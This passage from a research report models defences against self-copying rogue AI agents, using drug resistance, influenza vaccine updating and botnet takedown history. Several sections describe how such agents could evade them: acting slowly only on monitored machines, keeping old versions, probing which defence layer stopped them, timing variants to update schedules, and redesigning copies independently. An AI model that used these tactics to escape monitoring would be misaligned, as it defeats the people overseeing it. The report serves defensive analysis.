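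Adding a fixed delay to each generation slows fast lineages more than slow ones. An extra hour cuts a lineage's growth rate by more than half if its generations last 54 minutes, but by only 4% if they last a day. Defences that force copies to act slowly would therefore work best against the lineages that adapt fastest.

However, an agent has several ways to reduce these drawbacks. It could switch to a smaller model, which takes less time to send. This would be compensatory evolution if the smaller model could still complete the whole copying process. The agent could also move slowly only on machines where it detects monitoring, and so lose almost no speed elsewhere.

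An agent can also save old versions of itself. If defenders withdraw a defence, the agent can go back to a faster version that lacks resistance, then restore the slower, resistant one if the defence returns. Bacteria that lose a resistance gene have to evolve or acquire it again. Temporarily withdrawing a defence in the hope that resistance will disappear is therefore less promising against software than against bacteria.

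Researchers could measure how much evasion handicaps an agent's copying by running evasive and ordinary agents together in an isolated network without defences and counting the surviving copies of each. Timing one copying attempt would not be enough. For 35 resistance mutations in Melnyk and colleagues' data, how fast a strain doubled on its own did not predict how well it competed with its sensitive counterpart.

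### Layers of defence against copied software

Several defences applied together resemble combination therapy if each can stop a copy on its own and no single change gets past them all. Suppose each generation has 10,000 new copies, and one in 1,000 happens to carry a change that gets past a given defence. Ten such copies then arise per generation on average. If a copy needs three independent changes, one for each of three defences, such a copy arises only once every 100,000 generations on average, or about every ten years at 54 minutes per generation.

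This calculation applies to blind change. An agent that can tell which layer stopped it can work on one layer at a time, even if all three are always active. The number of attempts it needs then depends on what it can learn from each failure. The times in the table assume that each attempt takes 100,000 tokens, or 3.6 minutes on one Nvidia B300.

| Chance that an attempt gets past one layer | Attempts if the agent sees which layer stopped it | Attempts if it sees only that it failed |
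|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 (under 2 hours) | 1,000 (2.5 days) |
| 1% | 300 (18 hours) | 1 million (nearly 7 years) |

Defenders can therefore benefit greatly from hiding which layer of defense caught a copy. They can do this by removing copies after a delay and in the same way for every layer, since an error message or an immediate block would reveal which one was responsible. An agent that obtains the security software can still test itself against it in private, so at least one layer should run where the agent has no access, such as at an internet provider.

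Incomplete coverage has the same effect as uneven drug levels. If three layers each independently cover 90% of machines, only 73% of machines have all three, and 2.7% have just one. Among two million machines, a copy would have to get past only one layer on 54,000 and no layers on another 2,000. A lineage could survive on these machines while it worked out how to enter the rest. As with lamivudine, the layer that covers the most machines would often be the only one present, so extending the other layers may help more than improving that one.

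Cross-resistance is probably a bigger danger for software than for HIV. An agent that steals an administrator's password may be able to switch off every layer of defense on a machine. Switching to a more capable model could also improve its chances against all the layers. The layers should therefore depend on different things and different people. For example, a software company could patch the security hole, an internet provider could watch for unusual transfers, and a cloud provider could check who rents its GPUs.

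Defenders usually release each defence as soon as it is ready, much as doctors once added HIV drugs one at a time. Waiting to release several together would make adaptation harder, but it would leave machines exposed in the meantime. The delay would probably do more harm than good when copies are already using a security hole. Waiting makes more sense for a detection method that agents could easily evade once they knew about it.

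### Refuges and low doses against software

Bt refuges slow resistance mainly because resistant insects mate with sensitive ones and have offspring that the crop can kill. A resistant agent reproduces by copying all its files, without mating, so its copies are resistant too, however many sensitive agents run on other machines. Agents can combine files from two lineages, but they would try to keep the useful parts of both, which would spread resistance instead of diluting it.

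Leaving some machines unprotected would still weaken selection. In the earlier filter example, putting the filter on only half the machines would more than halve the quieter variant's advantage. But the number of ordinary copies would then hold steady instead of declining, and those copies would keep producing new variants. A deliberate refuge would therefore slow the spread of existing variants but give the population more time and more chances to adapt.

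The argument for low doses also applies poorly to rogue AI. It requires ordinary copies to hold back resistant ones, which they might do by occupying scarce GPU servers. But ordinary copies would do damage too, and could share any solutions they found with the resistant ones. Defenders can instead keep resistant copies off the freed servers by patching each one after removing a copy, whereas a doctor who clears an infection usually can't make the patient immune at the same time.

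Defenders can also use measures, such as closing a cloud account, that stop all copies, including resistant ones. Day and Read favour a high dose in this situation. But the cloud provider has to know which accounts to close, and the more widely it acts without knowing, the more legitimate customers it cuts off.

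## What happens when a defence is updated on a fixed schedule?

Defenders can also accept that a defence will wear out and replace it regularly. The influenza vaccine is the best-known example. Because the virus keeps changing, the WHO convenes experts twice a year to decide what the next vaccine should contain (WHO, 2026). Manufacturers make about 1.5 billion doses a year. Many software companies also release security updates on fixed dates.

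### From sample to syringe

CDC's *Selecting Viruses for the Seasonal Influenza Vaccine* describes how WHO chooses the viruses. Steven Rockman and Karen Laurie, who work for the vaccine manufacturer CSL Seqirus, describe production in *Understanding the Implications of Delaying Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Recommendations* (2025). In the northern hemisphere, the cycle has five steps:

1. All year, 152 national centres in more than 129 countries test samples from patients and send representative viruses to five international laboratories. CDC, which runs one of these, sequences about 11,800 viruses a year and tests the immune properties of about 2,400.
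2. In late February, WHO recommends three viruses, one for each main group in circulation. Each country then makes its own decision.
3. Laboratories cross each chosen virus with one that grows well. They do much of this before February, at the risk of preparing the wrong virus.
4. Manufacturers grow the viruses, test the vaccine's strength and fill syringes. They make 89% of influenza vaccines in hens' eggs.
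5. The first people are vaccinated in August or September, 22 to 26 weeks after the decision. Influenza usually peaks about nine months after the decision.

When a defence is updated on a fixed schedule, a variant that appears just after one update is decided can't be included until the next. Maloney, Reeves and colleagues report in *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness* that CDC first identified subclade K, a new branch of H3N2 influenza, in June 2025. WHO had already chosen the viruses for that winter's vaccine. According to CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*, it added the new variant in February 2026 for vaccines due from August. Updating the vaccine therefore took at least 14 months from when the variant was identified, with about eight months before the decision and six for production.

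### How fast the virus moves

Antibodies recognise influenza by its surface proteins. As these proteins mutate, a process virologists call antigenic drift, antibodies from earlier infections and vaccines bind to them less well.

Laboratories measure antigenic distance by diluting blood serum until it no longer blocks a virus. The serum usually comes from ferrets exposed to only one strain. If it has to be twice as concentrated to block a newer strain as to block the original one, the two strains are one antigenic unit apart. An eightfold difference is three units, because 2³ is 8.

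In 2004 Derek Smith and colleagues made a map from 35 years of such tests. *A Complex Dance* explains that they used 273 viruses and 79 ferret sera, and placed the viruses so that distances on the map matched the test results. H3N2 viruses formed clusters. They moved little on the map for some years, then jumped to a new cluster.

In *Integrating influenza antigenic dynamics with molecular evolution*, Bedford, Suchard and colleagues (2014) combined this kind of map with the viruses' family tree. The first column of figures below gives their estimates, and the other two apply them to the nine months between WHO's decision and the winter peak.

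| Virus | Units per year | Units in nine months | Fall in the serum's blocking strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/H3N2 | 1.01 | 0.76 | 41% |
| A/H1N1 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 28% |
| B/Victoria | 0.42 | 0.32 | 20% |
| B/Yamagata | 0.32 | 0.24 | 15% |

Laboratories have not detected B/Yamagata in recent years, so WHO no longer recommends including it in vaccines. The drift rates are also long-run averages. *Epistasis facilitates the long-term antigenic evolution of the influenza B virus hemagglutinin* found that one cluster of B/Victoria viruses drifted by only 0.087 units a year before 2000.

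### A model of lag

Suppose that a target drifts at a rate v and that defenders need a time L to turn a decision into a working update. If they release an update every C days, each version is L days old when it comes into use and L + C days old when the next one replaces it. Its average age is L + C/2. If each unit of drift costs a share k of the protection, then

average loss = k × v × (L + C/2)

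Most influenza infections come in one season, so the vaccine's average age at the time of infection is about nine months, measured from the choice of strains to the season's peak. Halving this age would help as much as halving the virus's drift rate, because either would halve the distance between vaccine and virus. This holds even if protection falls faster at large distances than at small ones.

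The same holds if the virus changes in jumps. Bedford and colleagues label 14 clusters of H3N2 between 1968 and 2009, about one every three years. If jumps come at random, the chance of at least one within nine months is about 21%. Halving either the period or the rate of jumps lowers that chance to 11%.

In practice, the lag starts when the virus is sampled, before WHO chooses it for the vaccine. For the 2025–26 egg-based vaccines, WHO chose the H3N2 virus A/Croatia/10136RV/2023, which was sampled in 2023. By the winter peak, that sample was at least about two years old, so H3N2 would have moved about two units at its average rate.

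### Does a poor match mean poor protection?

Vaccine effectiveness is the percentage by which vaccination lowers the risk of illness. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing patients who test positive for influenza with similar patients who test negative. For example, Separovic, Sabaiduc and colleagues (2026), in *Interim 2025/26 influenza vaccine effectiveness estimates with immuno-epidemiological considerations*, found that 303 of 1,696 Canadian patients with H3N2 had been vaccinated, compared with 739 of 2,752 patients without influenza. Dividing the odds of vaccination in the two groups gives

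effectiveness = 1 − (303 ÷ 1,393) ÷ (739 ÷ 2,013) ≈ 41%

Adjusting for age and other differences changed this to 40%. The table shows CDC's estimates for the United States, except for 2020–21, when too little influenza circulated for an estimate.

| Season | Effectiveness | Season | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 52% | 2019–20 | 39% |
| 2014–15 | 19% | 2021–22 | 36% |
| 2015–16 | 48% | 2022–23 | 30% |
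| 2016–17 | 40% | 2023–24 | 44% |
| 2017–18 | 38% | 2024–25 | 56% |
| 2018–19 | 29% | 2025–26 | 36% |

The last two figures are preliminary and come from a much larger set of medical records than the earlier ones. For adults in 2025–26, the estimate from a smaller CDC network of outpatient clinics was only 22%.

The flu vaccine's worst season, 2014–15, fits the lag model. The H3N2 virus that spread differed from the one in the vaccine, and BioPharma-Reporter's *Long manufacturing timeline hampers annual flu vaccine strain selection, experts say* (2015) linked the vaccine's failure to the months that production takes. A drifted H3N2 virus also circulated in 2018–19, when the vaccine was 29% effective.

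The 2025–26 season fits less well. Separovic and colleagues tested 79 viruses from subclade K or very similar to it, and none matched the vaccine. About three-quarters were at least four units away, or about four years of average drift. Yet the vaccine was 37% effective against subclade K. It was only 31% effective against H1N1, although 52 of the 53 H1N1 viruses tested matched it. The H1N1 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 50%. In the United States, most influenza B viruses had also drifted from the vaccine, but it was 63% effective against them in adults in the larger set of records.

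Vaccine effectiveness varied elsewhere. *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* reports 25% to 45% against influenza A in Europe, and *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K* reports 23.5% against all influenza in Beijing.

Immunity from earlier infections probably explains much of the difference between the laboratory tests and the results in patients, because ferrets that have been exposed to only one strain lack it. Researchers at the Francis Crick Institute tested blood from 243 people, and most already had antibodies that recognised subclade K, according to Gavi's *What happened to the feared ‘subclade K’ flu strain?*.

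In Canada, people born before about 1997 were less likely to catch H3N2 than younger people. Separovic and colleagues suggest this is because the virus gained sugar molecules in the late 1990s that hid one part of its surface protein, and subclade K has lost some of them. People who first encountered the virus before the late 1990s may still have antibodies against the exposed part.

Existing immunity also makes vaccine effectiveness harder to interpret. If unvaccinated people are already well protected, the vaccine adds less protection, so its measured effectiveness falls even if it matches the virus.

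### Errors that come from eggs

A vaccine can also be a poor match for the circulating virus because of how manufacturers make it. A human virus grown in eggs can acquire mutations that help it grow there but change the part that antibodies recognise. The H3N2 virus in most 2025–26 vaccines had such a mutation, called D186A. Separovic and colleagues cite data suggesting that it made the vaccine an even worse match for subclade K.

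Growing the virus in cells or making only its protein would avoid this kind of error, but choosing the virus later would not. WHO therefore recommends separate viruses for egg-based vaccines and for other types.

### Would a later choice help?

If WHO chose the viruses later, it could use newer data, but manufacturers would have less time. Rockman and Laurie estimate that a four-week postponement would shorten production from 25 weeks to between 15 and 17. The loss would be eight to ten weeks because laboratories could not prepare the new viruses in advance. Rockman and Laurie's employer has an interest in keeping the present timetable, but they also cite a modelling study of nine past northern seasons. A later choice would have helped in only one season, when the necessary data arrived three to four months after the usual decision.

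Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry genetic instructions for a viral protein, so manufacturers don't have to grow the virus. In 2022 and 2023, updated mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 became available 11 to 17 weeks after the strain was chosen. If influenza vaccines took that long instead of about 24 weeks, WHO could choose strains 7 to 13 weeks later. The time from choice to peak would fall from 39 weeks to between 26 and 32, and the average loss from drift would fall by 18% to 33%.

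In August 2026 US regulators approved the country's first mRNA influenza vaccine, Moderna's mFlusiva. In a trial of about 40,800 adults aged 50 and over, influenza infected 2.0% of those who received it and 2.8% of those who received a standard vaccine, a relative reduction of 26.6% (Gounder, 2026, *This season's flu shot is a partial match again*). The mRNA vaccine may have done better partly because it avoids the mutations that arise when the virus is grown in eggs, but the trial didn't test whether choosing the viruses later would help. WHO announced the viruses for mRNA and egg-based vaccines together in February (*Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines*, 2026).

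### Aiming ahead of the virus

Defenders can also try to predict where the virus will be. In 2014 Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a model that forecasts each H3N2 strain's share of infections a year ahead:

share next year = share now × e^f

Here f is the strain's growth advantage over the average. The model estimates f by counting mutations at the sites where antibodies bind, which help the strain, and mutations elsewhere, which probably harm it. A strain with a 5% share and an f of 2 would grow to about 37%. In tests on past seasons, the model correctly predicted 93% of cases in which a group of related strains grew and 76% of cases in which one declined.

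VaxSeer, which Wenxian Shi, Regina Barzilay and colleagues published in 2025, uses machine learning to predict how common each strain will be and how well a candidate vaccine would block it. They compared its choices with WHO's over ten past seasons, using laboratory tests of how well antibodies blocked the viruses that later spread. VaxSeer's choice was better in nine seasons for H3N2, and equal or better in six for H1N1. Better use of the data available in February may therefore help more than waiting for newer data. But these retrospective laboratory comparisons don't show how many infections VaxSeer's choices would have prevented.

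A broadly protective vaccine makes distance matter less, which lowers k in the lag model. *A vaccine central in A(H5) influenza antigenic space confers broad immunity* describes such a vaccine for H5 bird influenza. The researchers mapped 127 variants and designed a vaccine that sits near the middle of the map. If variants are spread along a line, the farthest variant from a vaccine in the middle is half as far away as the farthest variant from a vaccine at one end. A central vaccine suits H5, which has many branches at once, better than H3N2, which keeps moving away from its old positions.

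### Scheduled security updates

In this model, releasing software updates more often helps little if each one still takes a long time to prepare. The last column below gives the average age of the defence in generations, each lasting 54 minutes as in the Palisade experiments.

| Preparation time | Time between updates | Average age | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 45 days | 1,200 |
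| 30 days | 7 days | 33.5 days | 890 |
| 10 days | 30 days | 25 days | 670 |
| 10 days | 7 days | 13.5 days | 360 |

These ages assume that every machine installs an update immediately, but many stay unpatched for much longer. Influenza passes from one person to the next in about three days, so nine months is about 90 generations. A defence against AI copies would be equally up to date if its average age were three months for copies with one-day generations, or 3.4 days for copies with 54-minute generations. This comparison assumes that AI copies drift as much per generation as influenza does, which nobody has measured.

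The larger problem is that a capable agent, unlike influenza, can read the update notes and time its variants to the schedule. If updates are monthly and each takes 30 days to prepare, a variant that appears at a random time waits an average of 15 days for work on the next update to start and another 30 days for that update to arrive, even if defenders notice it immediately. An agent that knows the schedule could extend those 45 days to 60 by releasing each new variant just after work on an update has started.

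Completely random update times would not solve this. If updates still came every 30 days on average, any variant would have an average of 30 days before the next cut-off, whenever it appeared. Defenders would do better to start work as soon as they detect a variant.

An agent can also study the update itself, as human attackers already do with published fixes. The distance between defence and target then doesn't grow gradually. Suppose that an update stops every copy, an agent needs B days to find a way round it, and defenders need R days to respond. If this repeats, the defence works for

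share of time protected = B ÷ (B + R)

If B is 5 days and R is 30, the defence works only 14% of the time. Either halving R to 15 days or doubling B to 10 days raises this to 25%. Keeping detection methods secret is one way to increase B.

Publishing a forecast has a similar drawback, because an AI agent that reads a prediction of its next move can choose a different one. WHO does not have this problem with influenza, since announcing which viruses it expects does not change how influenza evolves.

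## How has malware adapted to its defenders?

Malware is the closest precedent for software that spreads while people try to remove it, but it has adapted mostly because programmers redesigned it. Many malicious programs automatically scramble or re-encrypt their own files so that no two copies look alike to an antivirus scanner. This doesn't change what the programs do, so a defence that watches behaviour can still catch every copy. Malware has almost always needed a programmer to give it a new way to spread or receive orders. Its history is therefore evidence of how fast people redesign software under pressure, not of how fast software evolves on its own.

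Most of the cases below are botnets, networks of infected machines that receive commands from control servers. Defenders usually attack the servers, because there are far fewer of them than infected machines.

### Conficker and the 50,000 domains

Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, appeared 29 days after Microsoft released a patch for the security hole it used. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

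Each day, all the computers infected with Conficker generated the same new list of 250 domains (internet names such as example.org) and checked them for instructions. The malware's author needed to register only one of these domains, so defenders had to block them all. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) recounts that one small organisation was at first registering 500 domains a day with its own money. In February 2009, Microsoft, security researchers and the registries that manage domain endings such as .org formed a coalition to share the work.

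| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 October 2008 | Microsoft releases the patch |
| 21 November 2008 | Version A appears, with 250 domains a day |
| 29 December 2008 | Version B also spreads through USB sticks and disables antivirus software |
| 12 February 2009 | Microsoft announces the coalition |
| 20 February 2009 | Microsoft receives reports of a new version |
| Late February or early March 2009 | Researchers identify version C, which will choose from 50,000 domains a day from 1 April |
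| 7 April 2009 | Version E installs other criminals' software |

The date of the jump to 50,000 is uncertain. Piscitello gives 20 February, eight days after the announcement. The Rendon Group describes an interim version in mid-February and places the larger change in late February, but its list of versions dates that change to 4 March. The author may have needed longer than the 20 days from the announcement to 4 March, because defenders had been registering Conficker's domains since January at the latest.

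Version C used 110 domain endings instead of eight, and infected computers could also pass updates directly to each other. The coalition had less than three weeks to organise blocking with more than 100 countries, and some registries refused to act without a court order.

Blocking nearly all the domains would not have been enough. Each day, every infected computer tried 500 of that day's 50,000 domains. If the coalition blocked 99% of them, 500 would remain open. An author who registered ten of those each day would reach about 10% of the infected computers on the first day and 95% within a month, assuming each computer chose at random again every day.

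The author moved nearly a million computers to version C, but coalition members still considered the blocking a success because it kept the author from regaining control of the whole botnet. They were less successful at removing the worm, which remained on about seven million computers in October 2009. Version C declined the most, although it was the hardest version to cut off from its author. The number of internet addresses with version C fell from over a million in April to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December, while the count for versions A and B levelled off.

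### Mirai after its code became public

Mirai infected cameras, routers and other small devices by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. Manos Antonakakis and colleagues estimated in 2017 that it peaked at about 600,000 devices. Its author published the code at the end of September 2016, which let anyone make a new version.

Within eight weeks, somebody had modified Mirai to attack a flaw in home routers. The attack disrupted service for about 900,000 customers of Deutsche Telekom, which released a fix within days. Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty in December 2017, but this did not stop the many other people who had the code. Unit 42's *Mirai variant Echobot resurfaces with 13 previously unexploited vulnerabilities* describes a later descendant whose developers had added attacks on 13 more security flaws.

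After the code was published, many groups designed variants, rather than just one. This resembles a population evolving in separate lineages, except that the designers could read and copy each other's work. Defenders could also read the original code.

### Emotet, Lumma and Danabot

Emotet spread through email and installed other criminals' malware for a fee. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers and used them to send infected computers an update that deleted Emotet that April. It returned in mid-November, almost ten months after the takedown, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version on computers it already controlled. Emotet's operators had lost all the computers they had infected but still had the code and a way to distribute it.

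Lumma, a program for stealing passwords, recovered much faster. In May 2025 Microsoft and its partners seized or blocked about 2,300 of its domains. The US Justice Department also seized two of the sites that Lumma's customers used. The operators announced three replacements the next day, and the department seized those a day later. By July, the security company Trend Micro found that Lumma's activity was close to its former level.

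Danabot, another password stealer, took longer to reappear. In the same month as the Lumma operation, police seized its servers and US prosecutors charged 16 people. The security company Zscaler found a new version in November, six months later.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Two recent botnets of household devices recovered fastest. In the third quarter of 2025, Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai, had an estimated one to four million infected machines (Yoachimik and Pacheco, *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*). Its operators then built Kimwolf for Android TV boxes. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* suggests that they redesigned the program because security products already recognised Aisuru.

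The Kimwolf botnet had about 800,000 devices by mid-October 2025, and XLab put it at over 1.8 million in December. The network company Lumen blocked more than 550 Aisuru and Kimwolf control servers in four months, or nearly five a day. Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* reports that the operators restored service within hours of the first blocks.

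XLab recorded Kimwolf's operators adapting to two takedowns in December. On 4 December an unknown party disabled one of Kimwolf's control domains, and two days later XLab found a new version with six new domains. Another takedown followed on 10 December. By 12 December, the operators had put their server addresses in a record on the Ethereum blockchain, which no domain company can delete.

The operators needed about two days to get round a takedown, and the defenders needed about four to disable the new domains. Under the formula from the section on scheduled updates, takedowns at that pace would disrupt the botnet for roughly 2 ÷ (2 + 4), or one-third, of the time, even if each one cut off every device.

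Kimwolf could also replace lost machines quickly. In KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, the researcher Benjamin Brundage describes seeing Kimwolf grow from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. If "almost nothing" meant 1,000 devices, the botnet doubled every four to five hours. Anthropic estimated that AI copying itself across similar devices would double in number every few days. But Kimwolf's program was tiny, and its operators installed it centrally through a commercial service that routes traffic through people's home connections. They also reinfected devices that nobody had patched.

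Brundage warned the affected services on 17 December, and the main one reported a fix only eight days later, but attackers had already been using the flaw for months. When Brundage's company published the details in January, Kimwolf's growth slowed somewhat, but rival botnets copied its method, as KrebsOnSecurity later reported.

In March 2026, police in three countries seized servers and domains used by the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf and two competitors. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts their combined size at over three million devices. In May, police arrested a 23-year-old Canadian whom prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf.

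The effect on Kimwolf is still unclear. In August, CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* described a version with several backup routes to its control servers, which the research team Unit 42 had found on 3 February, before the seizures. That version was a response to the December takedowns, so it doesn't show that Kimwolf recovered from the March operation. It also isn't certain that the same people wrote it.

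In November 2026, Google and other companies dismantled a different botnet, made up of 1.3 million TV boxes (KrebsOnSecurity).

### What lasting takedowns removed

GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, is the best-known botnet that never regained its size after a takedown. It had between 500,000 and a million infected computers, which passed messages to each other instead of relying on a few servers. In June 2014, investigators added their own machines to the network, so that infected computers contacted those machines instead of the operator. They also blocked the domains that the infected computers used as a backup way to reach the operator. A new version appeared five weeks later, but it had to start with almost no machines and stayed small.

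The table compares it with other cases, including Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam.

| Case | What defenders took | What they left | Time until it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srizbi, 2008 | Servers, and its backup domains while the money lasted | Infected computers and operators | About 2 weeks |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Servers and the links between infected computers | The alleged operator | 5 weeks, but it stayed small |
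| Emotet, 2021 | Servers and copies on infected computers | Code and most operators | Almost 10 months |
| Lumma, May 2025 | About 2,300 domains | Operators and code | Weeks |
| Danabot, May 2025 | Servers | Code and most operators | 6 months |
| Kimwolf, December 2025 | Some domains | Operators, other servers and vulnerable devices | About 2 days |

The median is about five weeks, but this is only a rough guide because these are famous cases and "returned" means anything from a replacement server to a new version that infected hardly anyone. The range is more informative. Operators who still controlled their infected machines, or could easily reinfect them, were running again within days or weeks. Those who lost their machines either took much longer, as with Emotet, or came back only on a small scale, as with GameOver Zeus.

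The security company FireEye lost control of the Srizbi botnet because it couldn't afford to keep registering the domains that infected computers would try next.

Digital signatures also limit what defenders can do with a captured server. Conficker and Kimwolf accepted only commands signed with a secret key, so researchers who took over a domain could count the infected machines but could not make them delete the malware. Police could have Emotet deleted from infected machines because they controlled the servers that sent its real updates.

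The evidence that arrests stop malware is mixed. The United States charged the alleged operator of GameOver Zeus but never caught him, and the takedown lasted anyway. Mirai's descendants multiplied even though its creators were convicted. Arrests should matter most when only a few people have the code and can still reach the infected machines.

Some botnets operate for many years before anyone disrupts them. Sality, whose infected computers communicate directly with each other, had been operating since 2003 by the time investigators disrupted it at the end of August 2026, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Only three months have passed since then, which is too short a time to call the takedown lasting.

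### Malware that uses AI

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported the first malware in active operations that used AI while it ran. TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (2025) lists five families of AI-based malware. A Russia-linked group used one of them, PromptSteal, against Ukraine. Another, PromptFlux, used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code so that scanners would not recognise it. Digital Watch's *Google flags adaptive malware that rewrites itself with AI* describes PromptFlux as experimental. The rewriting was meant to change its disguise, which older malware could already do without AI.

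Google Threat Intelligence Group's next update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), still mainly described productivity gains for attackers who used AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the most advanced case so far. A group linked to Russian espionage had built a system in which AI agents tested whether security products detected the group's malware. If any did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected, then prepared it for use. People chose the targets and stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

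This is directed search that uses actual security products as the test. It automates work that a programmer used to do each time defenders released a new detection rule. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now get round such rules faster than defenders can produce them, but it gives no times for either side. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, though nobody has measured how many it would have reached without AI. Rebuilding a file does little to evade defenders who look for unusual logins or network traffic.

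PromptFlux and the espionage group relied on models that ran on Google's and Anthropic's computers, so the companies could cut off their access. A self-copying agent with its own weights would not have this weakness. The laboratory worm that Guan and colleagues built used an open-weight model, so it did not depend on access that a company could cut off.

### If the designer travels with each copy

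In the cases above, relatively few people designed each new version of the malware. When defenders cut infected computers off from those people, the malware often stayed in place but stopped changing. A self-copying agent would not need outside designers, because the model that runs each copy can also redesign it. If defenders cut the links between copies, thousands of them would still be redesigning themselves separately.

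Suppose 10,000 isolated copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of finding a way round a new defence. The first solution arrives after 2.4 hours on average. If the copies' attempts are so similar that they amount to only 100 independent ones, the average rises to ten days.

Kimwolf's operators responded to a takedown in about two days. An agent running on fifteen TV boxes might take longer to redesign itself, even if its first attempt worked, because the boxes would need three days just to write 100,000 tokens.

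Arrests would be far less useful against self-copying AI. Kimwolf's alleged operator did little to separate his criminal accounts from his personal ones, and investigators connected him to the botnet through account, payment and message records (KrebsOnSecurity). Similar records could still reveal servers an agent had rented, but arresting the person who first released the agent would not stop its copies from changing. Publicity might also be a weaker deterrent. The Rendon Group considers it possible that attention from the press and security experts scared Conficker's author away from doing more damage.

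Anthropic's researchers also note that an AI worm would have no central off switch and could work out how to run on unfamiliar devices, as Stanciuc reports.

However, a population without a central author would find it harder to share improvements safely. Computers infected with Conficker could verify an update by checking for the author's signature. Independent copies would have to decide whether a solution from another copy was genuine, and defenders could offer false ones, much as investigators joined the GameOver Zeus network. A copy could test each solution before adopting it, which would take computing time, or rely only on its own discoveries.

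## How long do detection, patching and takedown take?

The earlier examples used a 30-day countermeasure cycle for illustration, and figures from ordinary cyberattacks suggest that this is about right. An intruder typically goes unnoticed for two weeks, and organisations need another two or three weeks to install a fix on most of the affected systems. A program that hides well or runs on neglected machines can last much longer.

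### Detection

Security companies measure detection by dwell time, the time between an intruder's first access and its discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. In espionage cases the median was 122 days, and intruders with a backdoor called Brickstorm stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find such a backdoor, they can't tell how the intruder got in or how far it went.

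Mandiant (2026) attributes the longer median largely to a group of long intrusions, often through routers and similar devices that lack the usual monitoring software. The increase therefore doesn't mean that defenders in general became slower.

The figures cover only break-ins that Mandiant investigated. They leave out intruders nobody has noticed, which makes the median too short. But companies may also deal with the easiest cases themselves, which would make the median too long.

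Detection would have to be much faster than this for takedowns to shrink a population of AI copies. Defenders may have to remove the average copy within hours or a few days to meet the threshold in *Ecology of AI Agents*. That threshold assumes that each copy's risk of removal is constant, but Crawley and Tanaka note that larger populations may be easier to detect. A self-copying agent should also be easier to notice than a spy, because it has to keep attacking new machines.

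### From patch to attack

Attackers can find a security hole by comparing a program before and after it is patched, then attack machines that don't have the patch yet. This used to take weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, note that the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch in 2017. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, attackers took a month or more for 16 of 25 flaws.

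Xiao and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. The model built its first working attack in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. These fixes reached users a median of 19 days after they were published in Firefox's source code. The model also built eight attacks from 21 Windows patches, without seeing any source code, at an average cost of about $2,000. Windows Autopatch, a relatively fast update service for company computers, takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

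These tests covered one step of an attack. The Firefox attacks worked against the JavaScript engine alone, not the whole browser, and the Windows attacks started from an ordinary user's account on the target machine. Xiao and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, with safeguards off. The second-best model, Opus 4.8, built two Firefox attacks and none for Windows, so in June a lineage running on an open-weight model would probably have done much worse than Mythos Preview. But Mozilla estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months.

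Attackers often don't need a patch to show them a flaw they can exploit. Kutscher finds that the first attack came a mean of about seven days before the patch's release. A few flaws that attackers had used secretly for months could account for much of this lead.

### Patching

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists security flaws that attackers have already used. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches examined how more than 13,000 organisations handled these flaws. According to CyberScoop, the organisations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The report's incidents happened between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so they predate the models that Xiao and colleagues tested.

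*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives more detail from Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of cases (each being one flaw on one system) were still open, up from 27% a year earlier. About 9%, or 47 million cases, showed no sign of being fixed.

The median time from finding a case to closing it stayed at nine days, but the number of cases rose from 69 million to 527 million in four years. The nine-day median covers individual cases, probably only closed ones, while Verizon's figure of 43 days seems to be the time an organisation takes to fix a flaw everywhere.

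Qualys sells automated patching, so it has an interest in Abbasi's conclusion that manual patching has reached its limit. Its customers pay for help finding unpatched systems, so other organisations may well be slower to patch. Xiao and colleagues name industrial controllers, medical equipment and household devices as especially exposed. Some can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods, and others depend on the manufacturer for new software. The cheap TV boxes in the Anthropic experiment are household devices of this kind.

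### Why the median is misleading

A simple survival curve fits Abbasi's two figures. If 9% of cases never close and the rest close at a constant rate, the share still open after t days is

share open = 0.09 + 0.91 × e^(−t/22.4)

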